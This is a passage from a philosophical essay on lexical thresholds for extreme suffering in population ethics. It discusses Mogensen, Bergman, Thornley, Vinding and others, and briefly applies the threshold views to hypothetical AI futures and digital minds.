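Mogensen cannot take seriously the idea of giving up transitivity, though a few philosophers have done so. Without transitivity, the ranking of populations could be circular, like the ranking of fruit in the money pump.

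Giving up separability would mean that the number of people in ancient Egypt, and how well they lived, could affect whether it is good to have a child today. The best-known theories of this kind let each extra good life add less value than the one before. Calvin Baker, in *Non-Archimedean population axiologies* (2025), describes a strange result. Suppose that good lives can never add up to more than 100, and that each barely bad life counts for −1. A planet with a vast number of wonderful lives and one barely bad life is then worth about 99. But 200 such planets are worth at most 100 − 200 = −100, so adding good planets has made the universe bad. The theory doesn't avoid Mogensen's conclusion either. If a tortured life counts for −10,000, good lives worth at most 100 in total can never make up for it.

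Completeness is easier to give up. In *Totalism without Repugnance* (2022), Jacob Nebel compares two Beatles albums, *Revolver* and *Rubber Soul*. Neither seems better, but they don't seem equally good either, since adding one great song to *Revolver* need not make it better than *Rubber Soul*. Populations might be incomparable in the same way, in which case the step from ten tortured lives to one fails. Nebel finds this attractive because he thinks it could be permissible to cure enough people's headaches instead of sparing a prisoner a few hours of torture, but not instead of sparing the prisoner a year of it. He now doubts that things can be incomparable in this way.

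Without completeness, however, the second half of the derivation still shows that happiness cannot make up for ten tortured lives. Even if the number is Mulgan's ten billion, this is a significant concession, because Mogensen cites an estimate that the expected number of future people is 10²⁸. For the expected number of tortured lives to stay below ten billion, each person's chance of such a life would have to be less than one in a billion billion.

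Giving up completeness also doesn't let anyone say that a world with one tortured life and enough happy ones is good. Baker finds it plausible that enough hellish lives would ruin any world, but he also thinks that a world of ten trillion heavenly lives and one hellish life seems good overall. He shows that these views can't both be true if separability and transitivity hold. If one such world is good, then a billion of them together are good, even though they contain a billion hellish lives, and the same goes for any larger number. Without completeness, one can say at most that the world with one hellish life is neither better nor worse than an empty one.

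Someone who gives up torture priority usually has to accept that enough barely bad lives would be worse than ten billion tortured ones. Some specialists don't find this conclusion repugnant, and Mogensen says his argument may be a reason to accept it. How bad the conclusion sounds depends on where the zero level is. Nebel points out that if most people in rich countries have lives barely worth living, the conclusion implies that a large enough population of people slightly worse off would be worse than billions of people tortured all their lives.

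Baker argues that anyone who takes this way out must go further. Suppose that enough barely bad lives can be worse than any number of tortured ones, but that ten wonderful lives are better than any number of barely good ones. If enough barely good lives can make up for any number of barely bad ones, then so can the ten wonderful lives, because they are better than the barely good ones. Some number of barely bad lives is worse than a trillion tortured lives, so the ten wonderful lives also make up for the trillion tortured ones. A natural way to avoid this is to say, as classical utilitarians do, that enough barely good lives are better than any number of wonderful ones.

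The last option is to deny that good lives can always be outweighed. Mogensen describes a theory that gives each life two numbers, one for what is deep and important, such as autonomy or meaning, and one for minor pleasures and pains. The first number has lexical priority. Suppose a wonderful life is (1, 0), a barely bad life (0, −1) and a tortured life (−50, 0). One wonderful life and a trillion barely bad ones add up to (1, −1,000,000,000,000), which ranks above an empty world at (0, 0). Adding 51 wonderful lives and one tortured life gives (1, 0), which also ranks above an empty world. Ten tortured lives are still worse than any number of barely bad ones. These pairs resemble the threshold view's (T, W), except that wonderful lives can make up for a loss in the first number, while nothing can make up for T.

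The drawback is that a single wonderful life could justify creating any number of people whose lives are not worth living. In a later version of his paper, which Baker quotes, Mogensen says that this may strike people as the most repugnant option of all. But accepting this view would greatly change how good we judge the world to be now. About 10,000 trillion ants are alive at any time, and a trout can leave 20,000 young, nearly all of which die before they can reproduce. Many such lives may be slightly bad, because they are very short and end painfully. If enough slightly bad lives can always outweigh good ones, animals like these could easily make the world bad on balance. If not, the best human lives might outweigh theirs, however many there are.

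The torture priority and always outweighable principles both concern arbitrarily large numbers of barely bad lives, so scope insensitivity makes intuitions about them as unreliable as those about the 70-year bargain. Of the five principles, torture priority seems the most doubtful, because it implies that no amount of a lesser harm can add up to a greater one. A few critics also reject it because it requires a threshold between two almost equally bad lives.

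### A threshold for lives and a threshold for moments

Mogensen's threshold applies to lifetime welfare, and Bergman's to how bad an experience is while it lasts. A person who spends one year in torment and 79 years happily crosses Bergman's threshold, but doesn't cross Mogensen's if the happy years make up for the torment. A person who spends 80 years in misery that never becomes torment doesn't cross Bergman's threshold, but might cross Mogensen's if those years make the life as bad as a tortured one.

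| Case | Person-years of torment | Lives below the whole-life threshold |
|---|---|---|
| One person in torment for 50 years | 50 | 1 |
| Fifty people, each with one year of torment and 79 happy years | 50 | 0 |
| One person with 80 years of misery short of torment | 0 | 1 |

Mogensen doesn't say whether either supposition is correct. He takes levels of lifetime welfare as given and leaves open how they depend on the moments of a life. Someone could accept his conclusion and add that a single year of torture puts a life below the threshold whatever else happens in it. The first two cases would then both count as serious, and happiness could not make up for torment even within one life. Someone else could accept it and say that a victim's own later happiness makes up for their suffering, though other people's happiness never could.

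The second position fits Nozick's protest against sacrificing one person for others, since someone who recovers from a painful operation benefits from it themselves. Knutsson considers it immoral to make happy people happier at the expense of someone whose life is bad, and denies that a satisfactory moral theory has to allow it. Mogensen's five principles include no such claim about fairness, so someone who thinks happiness can offset torment within lives but not between them has to defend that distinction separately.

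They also have to explain why the same argument doesn't work for the years of a single life. Nebel discusses a similar parallel. The philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart compared a million years of love and knowledge with the life of an oyster-like creature that feels only faint pleasure, and thought the oyster's life would be better if it were long enough. Nebel finds that as hard to believe as the claim that enough barely good lives are better than any number of excellent ones, and he would prefer a single solution to both problems. The parallel suggests replacing lives with years in Mogensen's argument. If ten years of torture are worse than any number of slightly unpleasant years, and enough slightly unpleasant years outweigh any number of happy ones, then one year of torture outweighs any number of happy years.

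The weak point of this version is separability, because the years of one life affect each other in a way that the lives of people on distant planets don't. Memories of torture can spoil the happy years that follow, and someone who recovers may come to see the suffering as part of a life they value. So it is reasonable to accept the principle for populations and reject it for years. Bergman's thought experiment obscures this difference by having one being live everyone's life. If all those lives count as a single very long one, a whole-life threshold might allow the bargain that Bergman refuses.

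### Which AI futures would cross each threshold

Suppose advanced AI helps a government control its people permanently. If the government tortures a million prisoners for a year each and then releases them into long, comfortable lives, it causes a million person-years of torment but perhaps no tortured lives. If it tortures 20,000 prisoners for 50 years each, it causes the same amount of torment and 20,000 tortured lives. Under a momentary threshold, the two cases are equally bad, but under a whole-life threshold, the second is far worse. If AI also let people live for centuries, many of the released prisoners would have time for enough happiness to make their lives good overall.

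The two thresholds can also lead to different judgments about how humanity ends. If AI systems killed all eight billion people with a disease that caused each of them one day of torment, this would add about 22 million person-years of torment. But most victims would have had lives worth living until then, so that day would push few of them below the whole-life threshold.

Digital minds, if they can suffer, raise the hardest cases because it is unclear where one of their lives begins and ends. A trillion of them that each ran for one hour in agony before being deleted would together spend about 114 million years in torment. Yet an hour-long life might be too short to count as tortured, just as Mogensen suggests that the brief lives of young animals may be only slightly bad even though they end in pain. If one mind went through all that agony without interruption, its single life would be worse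 than any human life has ever been. A company that erased a system's memory every hour might therefore change the number of tortured lives without changing how anything feels at any moment. This is a reason to doubt that a threshold on whole lives is enough by itself for such minds.

According to Mogensen, one can set the threshold so low that we cannot be sure anyone will ever live a life below it. This is easier to believe of humans, whose bodies limit how long agony can last, than of digital minds that could run for thousands of years. Advanced AI could therefore produce lives below even the lowest threshold anyone has reason to propose.

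## Two torments that feel almost the same

Wherever someone sets the threshold, a pain just above it can feel almost the same as one just below it. The best-known objection to the threshold view, the small-steps argument, relies on such pairs. Critics go from torture to a mild ache in steps so small that no single step seems to matter much, then ask which step ended the torment.

### From torture to a mild ache

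Suppose pains range in strength from 100, the worst torture, to 1, a mild ache, and every pain lasts a year. The sequence starts with one person at strength 100. At each step, the pain becomes one point milder, but ten times as many people have it.

Ten people at strength 99 seem clearly worse than one person at strength 100, because their pain is hardly any milder and there are ten times as many of them. The same seems true of every later step. If it is, then by transitivity 10⁹⁹ people with a mild ache are worse than one person under torture. A classical utilitarian accepts this. Supporters of the threshold view cannot, because mild aches add nothing to T, so they have to reject at least one step. If the threshold is at 70, it is step 31:

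| Step | Strength of the pain | People who have it | T, in person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 99 | 10 | 10 |
| 30 | 70 | 10³⁰ | 10³⁰ |
| 31 | 69 | 10³¹ | 0 |
| 99 | 1 | 10⁹⁹ | 0 |

Up to step 30, supporters agree that each step makes things worse. At step 31 they have to call the change an enormous improvement, although the pain is only one point milder and ten times as many people suffer it.

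The threshold view also rejects a trade between these two strengths that looks plainly good. Suppose a billion and one patients will all spend the next year in pain of strength 69. A doctor can cure a billion of them completely, but only in a way that raises the last patient's pain to 70. On the threshold view the doctor should refuse, because the cure would raise T from 0 to 1, even though the last patient might not notice the difference. The same problem arises with a threshold of 50 or 90, and dividing the scale into a million levels instead of a hundred makes the refusal look stranger.

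In *Incommensurability in Population Ethics*, Nebel (2015) discusses a proof by Gustaf Arrhenius and Wlodek Rabinowicz about complete and transitive rankings. If such a ranking makes some amount of torture worse than any number of mild aches, then somewhere in the sequence there must be two neighboring pains where some amount of the stronger is worse than any amount of the weaker. Suppose there were no such pair. Then for any number of people in pain at strength 100, some number at 99 would be at least as bad, some number at 98 would be at least as bad as that, and so on. After 99 steps, some number of mild aches would be at least as bad as the torture, which contradicts the starting assumption.

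*Against Lexical Suffering Focused Utilitarianism*, an essay by a friend of Bergman's, describes a mugger who threatens to put one person in extreme suffering unless you make a million people suffer just short of it. You agree, and the mugger asks for ten more victims, then ten more. Someone who holds the threshold view can never refuse on the grounds that there are too many victims.

The essay also considers letting pains short of the threshold add up until together they cross it. That would stop the mugger, but it makes the view absurdly sensitive. Once the world's total is just short of the threshold, one more pain about as bad as stepping on a Lego brick would outweigh the greatest happiness of any number of people. It might be good to accept a poke from a paper clip in exchange for ice cream, but bad if somebody had broken a leg 10,000 years earlier, which violates separability. Defenders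 therefore have good reason to set the threshold by the strength of each pain, even though this leaves them with the problem of neighboring pains.

### Thornley's two options

The philosopher Elliott Thornley, commenting on Bergman's essay as EJT, reduced the argument to a choice between two options. The first contains the strongest pain that happiness can outweigh and a population happy enough to outweigh it. The second contains the weakest pain that happiness cannot outweigh and a population that is n times better. On the threshold view, the first option is better no matter how large n is.

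Suppose that in the first option, one person spends a year in pain of strength 69, and a billion happy people die at 30. In the second, that person's pain has strength 70, and the billion people live happily to 90. The second option contains 60 billion more happy years, but T is 1 instead of 0, so a supporter of the threshold view has to choose the first. Thornley suggests similar gains, such as longer lives for people who would have died early, or relief for people whose suffering is intense but below the threshold.

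Scope insensitivity may explain why people refuse Bergman's bargain, but it cannot explain why Thornley's second option looks better, because people who cannot grasp 60 billion years will underestimate that option.

### Do neighboring pains exist?

Another commenter replied that Thornley's two pains may not exist. In the hyperreal model, which measures torment with unlimited numbers, there is no strongest pain that happiness can outweigh, because no finite number is the largest. There is also no weakest torment, because half of an unlimited number is still unlimited. Infinitely many levels lie between any pain that happiness can outweigh and any torment.

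Thornley answered that there are infinitely many numbers between 1,000,000 and 1,000,001, yet 1,000,001 is only slightly larger. He then restated the choice in terms of the temperature of a fire, which is the better answer because temperatures are real numbers. If happiness can outweigh the pain from cooler fires but not from hotter ones, there has to be a boundary, and two fires on either side of it can differ by a millionth of a degree.

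A commenter on *Against Lexical Suffering Focused Utilitarianism*, evidently Bergman, argues that pain just short of extreme suffering feels extremely different from it. Someone could make extreme suffering milder again and again and it would still be extreme, just as subtracting 1/3, then 1/9, then 1/27 and so on from 1 never gets down to 0.2. The commenter calls this an imperfect analogy, and the fire shows why. The subtractions never reach 0.2 because they keep shrinking, but a fire that cools by one degree at a time reaches a pleasant warmth after a few hundred steps. One of those steps has to take the pain across the gap between extreme suffering and milder pain, even if each step is only a thousandth of a degree. The hyperreal model describes what such a gap would be like, but it isn't evidence that cooling a fire ever produces one.

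### Steep prices before the threshold

Bergman made his compensation schedule rise ever more steeply toward the threshold so that the break would be less arbitrary. If making up for a pain of strength s again takes s/(5 − s) units of happiness, one pain of 4.999 is as bad as about 102 pains of 4.9. If each step makes the pain ten times worse by this measure, its strength passes 4.545, 4.950 and 4.995 but never reaches 5. No step on that path takes the happiness required from a finite amount to an infinite one.

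Equal steps in strength do reach the threshold, and the last one, from 4.999 to 5, raises the happiness needed to outweigh the pain from 4,999 to infinity. The steep schedule also has odd results below the threshold. Anyone who accepts it should refuse to spare a hundred people a pain of 4.9 if this would cause one person a pain of 4.999, which is only 2 percent stronger. A friend of Bergman's, commenting as Bruce, saw no argument for this kind of growth. He doubted that people who find the sudden break implausible would believe that outweighing a cluster headache dulled by a painkiller takes more happy lives than anyone could count.

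Classical utilitarians who think torment is astronomically but finitely bad have a similar problem. Another commenter imagined a scale of more than ten billion levels of headache, each ten times as bad as the last. A headache of level 10,000,000,010 is then ten billion times as bad as one of level 10,000,000,000. It would be right to give everyone on Earth the milder headache to spare one person the worse one, although the two are only ten levels apart.

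### Hot water

If a tiny physical change could make an enormous difference to how a pain feels, steps that are physically small might not be small in how they feel. Bruce considered an example that seems to support this. People will stay in water at 35°C for a very long time, but their tolerance falls rapidly above 40°C, and the change can feel abrupt.

He also explained why the example does not help. The nerve endings that detect painful heat start to fire at around 40°C. Below that temperature, warmer water causes hardly any more pain. Above it, the pain grows as more endings fire and fire more often. A break on the temperature scale may therefore be a smooth rise in nerve signals, and critics can define their steps by those signals, for example by silencing one nerve ending at a time. It is hard to believe that silencing one ending out of thousands could turn torment into a pain that a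 good holiday would make up for. The example also concerns the point where pain begins, so it tells us little about whether there is another break between severe pain and torment.

A defender of lexical thresholds could still compare torment to ice, which forms suddenly as water cools gradually. A comment on *infinite dust specks are worse than one torture* rejects such analogies because water and ice have different properties but can be compared by mass and temperature. Brains could still have a similar tipping point, perhaps where pain crowds out every other thought. But finding one would only show that torment is a different kind of experience. The defender would also have to argue that no number of milder experiences could be worse.

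### What Bergman conceded

Bruce put the problem to Bergman as a choice between two futures. In one, 70 years of torment come before a trillion happy human lives and a trillion happy pig lives. In the other, the torment is one hour shorter, but all the humans and pigs live in suffering just below the threshold. On Bergman's view, the second future is better.

Bergman at first replied that he was much more confident about trades between torment and happiness than about trades between one kind of suffering and another. He hoped that someone might consistently refuse the 70-year bargain and still choose the first of Bruce's futures. But it is hard to accept his claim about happiness without also accepting the one about suffering. Suppose that a million happy lives can make up for a thousand people suffering at strength 69, but that no number of happy lives can make up for one person suffering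 at strength 70.

1. The million happy lives and the thousand people at 69 are together at least as good as an empty world.
2. The million happy lives and the one person at 70 are together worse than an empty world.
3. By transitivity, the happy lives and the one person at 70 are worse than the happy lives and the thousand people at 69.
4. By separability, the happy lives make no difference, so one person at 70 is worse than a thousand people at 69.

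The same reasoning works for any number of people at 69 whose suffering happiness can make up for. It also does not require completeness, since an empty world is comparable with both of the others.

After more thought, Bergman moved away from his first reply and wrote that he had "updated nontrivially (though certainly not all the way)" toward thinking he was wrong that no happiness can make up for some suffering. He thought the objection more or less disproves this claim if a slight change in the cause of a pain always makes only a slight difference to how it feels, but he was unsure whether it always does. He still found it strange that refusing 70 years of torture commits someone to giving up endless bliss to make a pain very slightly milder, though he admitted that this was partly motivated reasoning. None of this affects his weaker claim about what the premises of utilitarianism imply.

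Thornley acknowledges that it is hard to argue convincingly that pains always form a sequence of small steps. He prefers a version of the argument that uses small changes in probability instead.

### Gustafsson's century of bliss

Johan Gustafsson criticized negative utilitarianism in a 2022 draft, and Magnus Vinding answered him in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson's “Against Negative Utilitarianism”*. Gustafsson's main case has two possible outcomes for the same people. Either everyone has a century of pure bliss and then a pinprick, or one person endures a century of torture while everyone else feels neither pleasure nor pain. If there are enough people, someone who only adds up suffering has to choose the second, because the pinpricks in the first together cause more suffering than the torture.

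Vinding points out that this does not affect the threshold view, on which no number of pinpricks is as bad as a century of torture. He then removes the bliss from the example, so that either everyone has a century without pleasure or pain followed by a minor pain, or one person endures the century of torture. Now classical utilitarians have to choose the torture too if the population is large enough. If the torture is as bad as a trillion minor pains, they must choose it for any population larger than a trillion. People who reject a threshold must accept a century of torture to prevent enough minor pains, unless they find another way to limit how pains add up. Vinding thinks classical utilitarians get Gustafsson's original case right only by accident, because the bliss happens to be on the same side as the pinpricks.

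Someone who finds this conclusion of the small-steps sequence unacceptable has to reject a step, which seems worse than accepting the conclusion. Judging that the torture is worse than a trillion minor pains requires a feeling for what a trillion means, which people lack, but they don't need it to judge that ten people at strength 69 are worse off than one at 70.

Vinding adds a harsher case that depends less on tiny pains. The choice is between two outcomes. In the first, everyone has a century without pleasure or pain. In the second, one person endures a century of torture, and everyone else has 50 years of torture, 50 years of equally intense pleasure and one extra moment of slight pleasure. With enough people, a classical utilitarian has to choose the second. Gustafsson had answered a related case by saying that people who disagree are imagining pleasures too weak to match the pains.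 Vinding objects that this assumes what classical utilitarians need to prove. He cites an informal survey of 99 people, in which about 45 percent said they would not endure one minute of intense suffering for any number of extra happy years. The survey is small, and the people who answered had probably never felt either the suffering or the pleasure in Vinding's case, but it shows that refusing such trades is not eccentric.

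Gustafsson has another case against views with a threshold. In one outcome, everyone has a century of pure bliss, after which one person has the briefest and mildest pain that counts as severe. In the other, everyone spends the century in pain just short of severe. These views require choosing the second outcome, however many people there are. This is harder to accept than Thornley's choice, because everyone gives up a century of bliss and suffers a century of near-torment to spare one person a moment of only slightly worse pain.

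Vinding offers two replies for people who accept an abrupt threshold. One, which draws on the philosopher Justin Klocksiem, puts the threshold between mere discomfort and genuine pain. Everyone in the second outcome then has only a century of mild discomfort, which sounds less terrible. But they would still lose a century of bliss to spare one person the slightest genuine pain, perhaps no worse than a thorn prick. The threshold view was supposed to let happiness outweigh thorn pricks, so this reply removes much of what distinguishes that view from the lexical form in Ord's classification.

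The other reply is that nearly every theory of value contains an abrupt break, since no number of neutral moments is as bad as one barely noticeable pain. That is true, but a barely noticeable pain is only slightly bad. On a scale of real numbers, a neutral moment is worth 0 and the faint pain might be worth −0.001. No number of zeros adds up to −0.001, but the two values are very close, and enough faint pains can equal any larger pain. A threshold between strengths 69 and 70, by contrast, puts an infinite difference between two pains that are both very bad.

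### Priority without a sharp break

Vinding's more important reply is that lexical priority does not require an abrupt threshold. He and Knutsson defend views on which one instance of extreme suffering is worse than any number of mild pains, even though no sharp line separates extreme suffering from mild pain.

The line could be vague and still matter. As Nebel points out, nobody can name the hair whose loss makes a man bald, but some men are bald and others are not. Ordinary morality also gives great weight to distinctions with unclear edges, such as whether someone gave free and informed consent. Many people would say it is wrong to kill one person for their organs to save two lives, but required if it would save a million, without knowing at what number the answer changes. Vagueness alone does not avoid Arrhenius and Rabinowicz's proof, however. If the ranking of pains is complete and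 transitive, one step in the sequence still has an infinite difference in badness, even if nobody can say which one.

The other way to avoid a sharp break is to give up completeness. Suppose someone accepts every threshold from 61 to 80 as reasonable, and calls one outcome worse than another only if it is worse on all twenty. One person at strength 80 is then worse than any number of people at 60, because the first pain is torment on all twenty thresholds and the second is torment on none. But ten people at 69 are neither better nor worse than one person at 70, because the one person's pain is worse if the threshold is exactly 70, while the ten people's pain is worse on the other nineteen thresholds. Torment can therefore have lexical priority over much milder pain without any pain having lexical priority over the one just below it.

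This also means that if the doctor could cure a billion people by raising one patient's pain from 69 to 70, the cure is no longer worse than doing nothing, but it is not better either. The doctor may go ahead, but may also leave a billion people in agony, which still seems wrong. Nebel reaches a similar result about excellent and mediocre lives and regards it as a drawback, though one much easier to accept than an abrupt break. This kind of ranking can also leave two futures unranked if they differ mainly in pains between 61 and 80. It seems to be the strongest reply to the small-steps argument, but it makes the threshold view less decisive, and much of that view's appeal is its decisiveness about torment.

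### How long torment has to last

Torment can also shrink to almost nothing in duration. Suppose a pain stays at strength 100 while its duration falls from a year to a day, a second and finally a microsecond. If every moment of such pain counts, a microsecond adds about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ person-years to T. Because that is more than zero, preventing it takes priority over preventing any amount of pain just below the threshold.

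A single human nerve impulse lasts about a millisecond, so a microsecond of torment may not be an experience at all. This fits Bergman's suspicion about the nanosecond on a hot pan. An experience lasting a tenth of a second is more plausible. The discussion of *infinite dust specks are worse than one torture* compares a tenth of a second of excruciating pain with ten years of annoying pain, and many people would prefer the tenth of a second.

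A supporter of the threshold view could require torment to last for some minimum time, but this creates another sharp line between nearly identical experiences. If the minimum is ten seconds, happiness can outweigh 9.9 seconds of torture but not 10. A torturer who paused briefly every nine seconds would never cause torment by this definition, even if he continued for years. To avoid this, supporters would have to count short pauses as part of the torment, and then say how long a pause can be before it separates one torment from the next.

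Longer minimum durations for torment lead to results like one Bruce described. If an hour-long cluster headache counts as torment and a five-minute one does not, preventing one hour-long attack takes priority over preventing a million five-minute attacks, which add up to more than 83,000 hours of the same pain.

Duration also undermines a reply that works against the original sequence. One commenter on *infinite dust specks are worse than one torture* rejects adding up suffering across people, because suffering exists only in the individual who feels it. Someone who agrees can deny that ten people at strength 99 are worse than one at 100. But the critic can apply the whole sequence to a single person, whose pain lasts ten times as long at each step. Almost anyone would choose a year at strength 70 over ten years at 69, and that choice involves only one person's suffering.

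The choice of minimum duration also affects whose suffering counts. Bruce noted that if a few seconds are enough, the largest amounts of extreme suffering may occur in fish, shrimp, flies and other small animals, which exist in vast numbers and may suffer only briefly. With a minimum of an hour, most of those animals would drop out of T, and victims of long illness and torture would make up much more of it.

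## A tiny chance of torment

Torment can be unlikely as well as brief. Nobody who has a child, starts a war or drives to work knows whether someone will end up in torment as a result, so supporters of the threshold view have to compare probabilities. They put minimizing expected torment first, so any chance of torment above zero outweighs every other good, which brings the view close to maximin.

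### Where the threshold view and maximin part

Suppose ten billion people could live in either of two worlds. In the flourishing world, each of them has 80 happy years, but there is a one-in-a-billion chance that one of them will spend a year in torment. In the dull world, nobody can be in torment, but each life is worth only one happy year. As expected pairs (T, W), the flourishing world is (0.000000001, 800 billion) and the dull world is (0, 10 billion).

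The expected torment in the flourishing world is about three hundredths of a second, which is more than zero, so the dull world is better on the threshold view. Maximin leads to the same choice, because the worst outcome in the flourishing world contains a year of torment and the dull world contains none. A classical utilitarian would choose the dull world only if a year of torment were more than 790 billion billion times as bad as a happy year is good.

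The two rules agree like this whenever one option carries no chance of torment and the other carries some. They can disagree when both options carry some chance:

| Option | Chance of torment | Person-years if it happens | Expected person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 | 1,000 |
| B | 1 in 10 | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |

Under maximin, B is better because its worst outcome is a thousand times smaller, and it would still be better if the chance of A's worst outcome fell to one in a trillion. On the threshold view, A is better because its expected torment is a hundred times smaller, but only as long as the chance of its worst outcome is below 1 in 10,000. At 1 in 5,000, A's expected torment would be 200,000 person-years and B would be better. So supporters of the threshold view have to be able to tell a chance of one in a million from one in 5,000, possibly for an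 event that has never happened.

Real choices nearly always look like A and B. Thornley, in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Prospect Axiology (Independently of Finite Fine-Grainedness)*, points out that anything we do that affects which people will live could lead to more than one population. Someone who decides to have a child doesn't know how many grandchildren will follow, and someone who decides against it can't rule out that the decision will prompt a minister to subsidize childcare. No one has an option like the dull world, where the chance of torment is exactly zero. In practice, then, the threshold view amounts to minimizing expected torment.

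Giving torment a value of minus infinity would express its priority, but A, B and a certainty of torment would then all have an expected value of minus infinity, and nobody could choose between them. Thornley shows the same problem for goods with a story by the philosopher Roger Crisp. A soul in heaven can have either the life of the composer Joseph Haydn or the life of an oyster that feels faint pleasure for as long as the soul likes. If Haydn's life had infinite value, a one-in-a-hundred chance of it would be worth as much as having it for certain. Pairs of numbers avoid this because they give what makes Haydn's life special a finite value, and a hundredth of that value is less than all of it. In the same way, the pair (T, W) lets a supporter of the threshold view prefer a small chance of torment to a large one.

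### The scaling argument

Bergman accepts that even the tiniest chance of torment takes priority, but he says he came to this view only after failing to talk himself out of it.

Bergman's argument relies on a rule that classical utilitarians also accept: multiplying both sides of a moral comparison by the same positive number never changes which side is better. Suppose a gamble guarantees one blissful life but carries a 10⁻¹⁰ chance of a lifetime of extreme torture. Multiplying it by 10¹⁰ gives a package of ten billion blissful lives and one certain lifetime of torture, so the gamble is good if and only if the package is. Bergman thinks the package is bad for the same reasons he would refuse the 70-year bargain, and he concludes that the gamble is bad too.

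The multiplication is easier to accept if we imagine ten billion people each taking the gamble separately. On average, one of them is tortured for a lifetime, and the chance that none are is about 37 percent. If a hundred billion people take the gamble, the chance of no torture falls to about 1 in 22,000, so letting everyone take it is nearly the same as creating the torture. Bergman adds that on some theories in physics, such as the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, even a very unlikely outcome happens somewhere. He admits to slight discomfort, because his brain tends to round such chances down to zero.

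However, the rule requires us to judge the gamble and the package alike, so someone who is sure that the gamble is good can conclude that the package is good too. Bergman's argument succeeds only if we have more reason to trust our reaction to the package than our reaction to the gamble.

People who aren't utilitarians can also reject the rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes a dispute among contractualists, who think that moral rules should be ones nobody could reasonably reject. Some judge a rule by what each person can expect from it in advance. They can allow everyone to run a tiny risk of catastrophe for a modest benefit, as people do when they cycle to the shops instead of walking. Others judge a rule by how things turn out, and ask how anyone could justify it to the few who suffer the catastrophe. A contractualist of the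 first kind could accept Bergman's gamble if everyone at risk also stood to gain, but still reject a package that condemns a known victim.

### Chocolate or vanilla

In reply to Bergman, Thornley described someone choosing between chocolate and vanilla ice cream. On the threshold view, this person should first work out which flavor leads to less expected extreme suffering. They should consider which flavor tastes nicer only if the two amounts are exactly the same.

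The amounts will hardly ever be equal. Chocolate stains clothes more than vanilla, so choosing it makes an extra drive home to change slightly more likely, and any drive could end in a crash with terrible burns. The same reasoning applies to holidays, careers and marriages. Thornley concludes that on this view we should basically never think about how happy our choices would make us.

Supporters could answer that nobody should calculate the risk of burns before buying ice cream. The philosopher R. Eugene Bales distinguished between a criterion of right, which determines which act is best, and a decision procedure, the method someone uses to choose. Someone who wants to minimize torment might do best by buying their favorite flavor without thinking, since the time is better spent on other things and cheerful people may work harder. Supporters could then buy ice cream like anyone else, but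 the objection would remain, because the pleasure of the ice cream would still matter only as a means of reducing torment.

A supporter could also say that the expected amounts of torment are equal for a person with no evidence either way, so taste can decide. But a small consideration can break such a tie. Once the person thinks of the stain, chocolate has slightly more expected torment than vanilla, and no difference in taste could make up for it.

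Classical utilitarians have a related problem. If the value of outcomes has no upper limit, a large enough prize can make a gamble better than a certain good, however small the chance of winning. Philosophers call this fanaticism. For example, a 10⁻²⁰ chance of winning 10³⁰ happy years is worth ten billion happy years in expectation. But for a classical utilitarian, a given amount of torment always stops mattering much if it becomes unlikely enough. Suppose a year of torment is as bad as a trillion happy years are good, and choosing chocolate ice cream adds 10⁻²⁰ person-years to expected torment. This is as bad as losing a third of a second of happiness, which is less than a nicer ice cream is worth.

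Thornley suggests replacing the threshold with an extremely steep exchange rate, on which it might take trillions upon trillions of years of bliss to make up for one second of cluster headache. He says this would have all the same practical implications without the theoretical problems. But those implications include the one about ice cream. If it takes 10²⁴ years of bliss to make up for a second of cluster headache, then adding 10⁻²⁰ seconds to the expected amount is as bad as losing 10,000 years of bliss. The ice cream case therefore counts against very steep exchange rates as well as thresholds, and only a much lower rate would let people choose ice cream by taste.

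Michael Huemer's *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (2010) raises a similar objection to all theories with lexical priorities. It considers Derek Parfit's suggestion that no quantity of lesser goods could make up for losing one of the best things in life, such as Mozart's music. Almost anyone has some chance of producing a masterpiece if somebody pays for their training. If any such chance takes priority, all charitable donations should go to art schools and none to people whose lives are barely worth living. On the threshold view, all donations should go to whatever prevents the most expected torment. That is less absurd, since many people already think the worst suffering should come first, but it still means nobody should ever donate to a children's theater.

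Absolute prohibitions have an even worse problem. If breaking a promise is always wrong, and any chance of wrongdoing makes an act wrong, then everything we do is wrong, because any act might break a promise we have forgotten. The threshold view avoids this result because it compares amounts, and among a few options at least one always has no more expected torment than any other.

### Thornley's risk argument

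Supporters can answer the small-steps argument by denying that pains form a series of small steps. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Clarifying lexical thresholds* mentions a view that puts the threshold where suffering becomes unbearable, meaning so intense that the sufferer cannot consent to it. On this view, the sufferer's judgment of the pain is what matters, and it could change suddenly even if a fire gets hotter by tiny degrees. Thornley's argument is designed to work even if that judgment does change suddenly.

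He developed it to repair six theorems in population ethics by Gustaf Arrhenius, each of which purports to show that no ranking of populations can satisfy a short list of plausible conditions. Other philosophers noticed that the theorems assume that a finite series of slight differences connects any two levels of welfare. People who believe in lexical priority reject this assumption, so they can escape the theorems. Thornley replaced the slight differences in welfare with slight differences in risk.

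Suppose one person will spend the next year with a mild headache, which happiness can make up for, and a vast number of other people have lives barely worth living. At each step in a series, the chance that the first person will be tortured instead rises by one in a billion. In return, a million of the other people get wonderful lives.

| Steps taken | Chance of torture | People with wonderful lives | Expected T, in person-years |
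|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 in a billion | 1 million | 0.000000001 |
| 500 million | 1 in 2 | 500 trillion | 0.5 |
| 1 billion | certain | 1,000 trillion | 1 |

Each step seems worth taking because it benefits a million people enormously and barely raises one person's risk of torture. If every step is an improvement, the last row is better than the first, by transitivity. Torture is certain in the last row, so this would mean that enough happiness for other people can make up for torture, which supporters of the threshold view deny.

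The argument works however far apart the two pains are, even if the headache is the mildest imaginable and the torture the worst. It requires only that a chance can rise from zero to one in a finite number of equal steps, which is true of any chance. As Thornley puts it, expected welfare levels are "finitely fine-grained, even if welfare levels are not".

The steps can also be much smaller. Thornley imagines a coin that lands heads with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰. If someone had flipped it a million times every millisecond since the Big Bang, the chance of even one head would still be less than 10⁻⁷³. He thinks enough wonderful lives can surely make up for adding a risk this small to one person's life. It would take 10¹⁰⁰ such steps to reach certain torture. Because that number is finite, the total number of wonderful lives needed would also be finite, even if each step required more than the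 one before.

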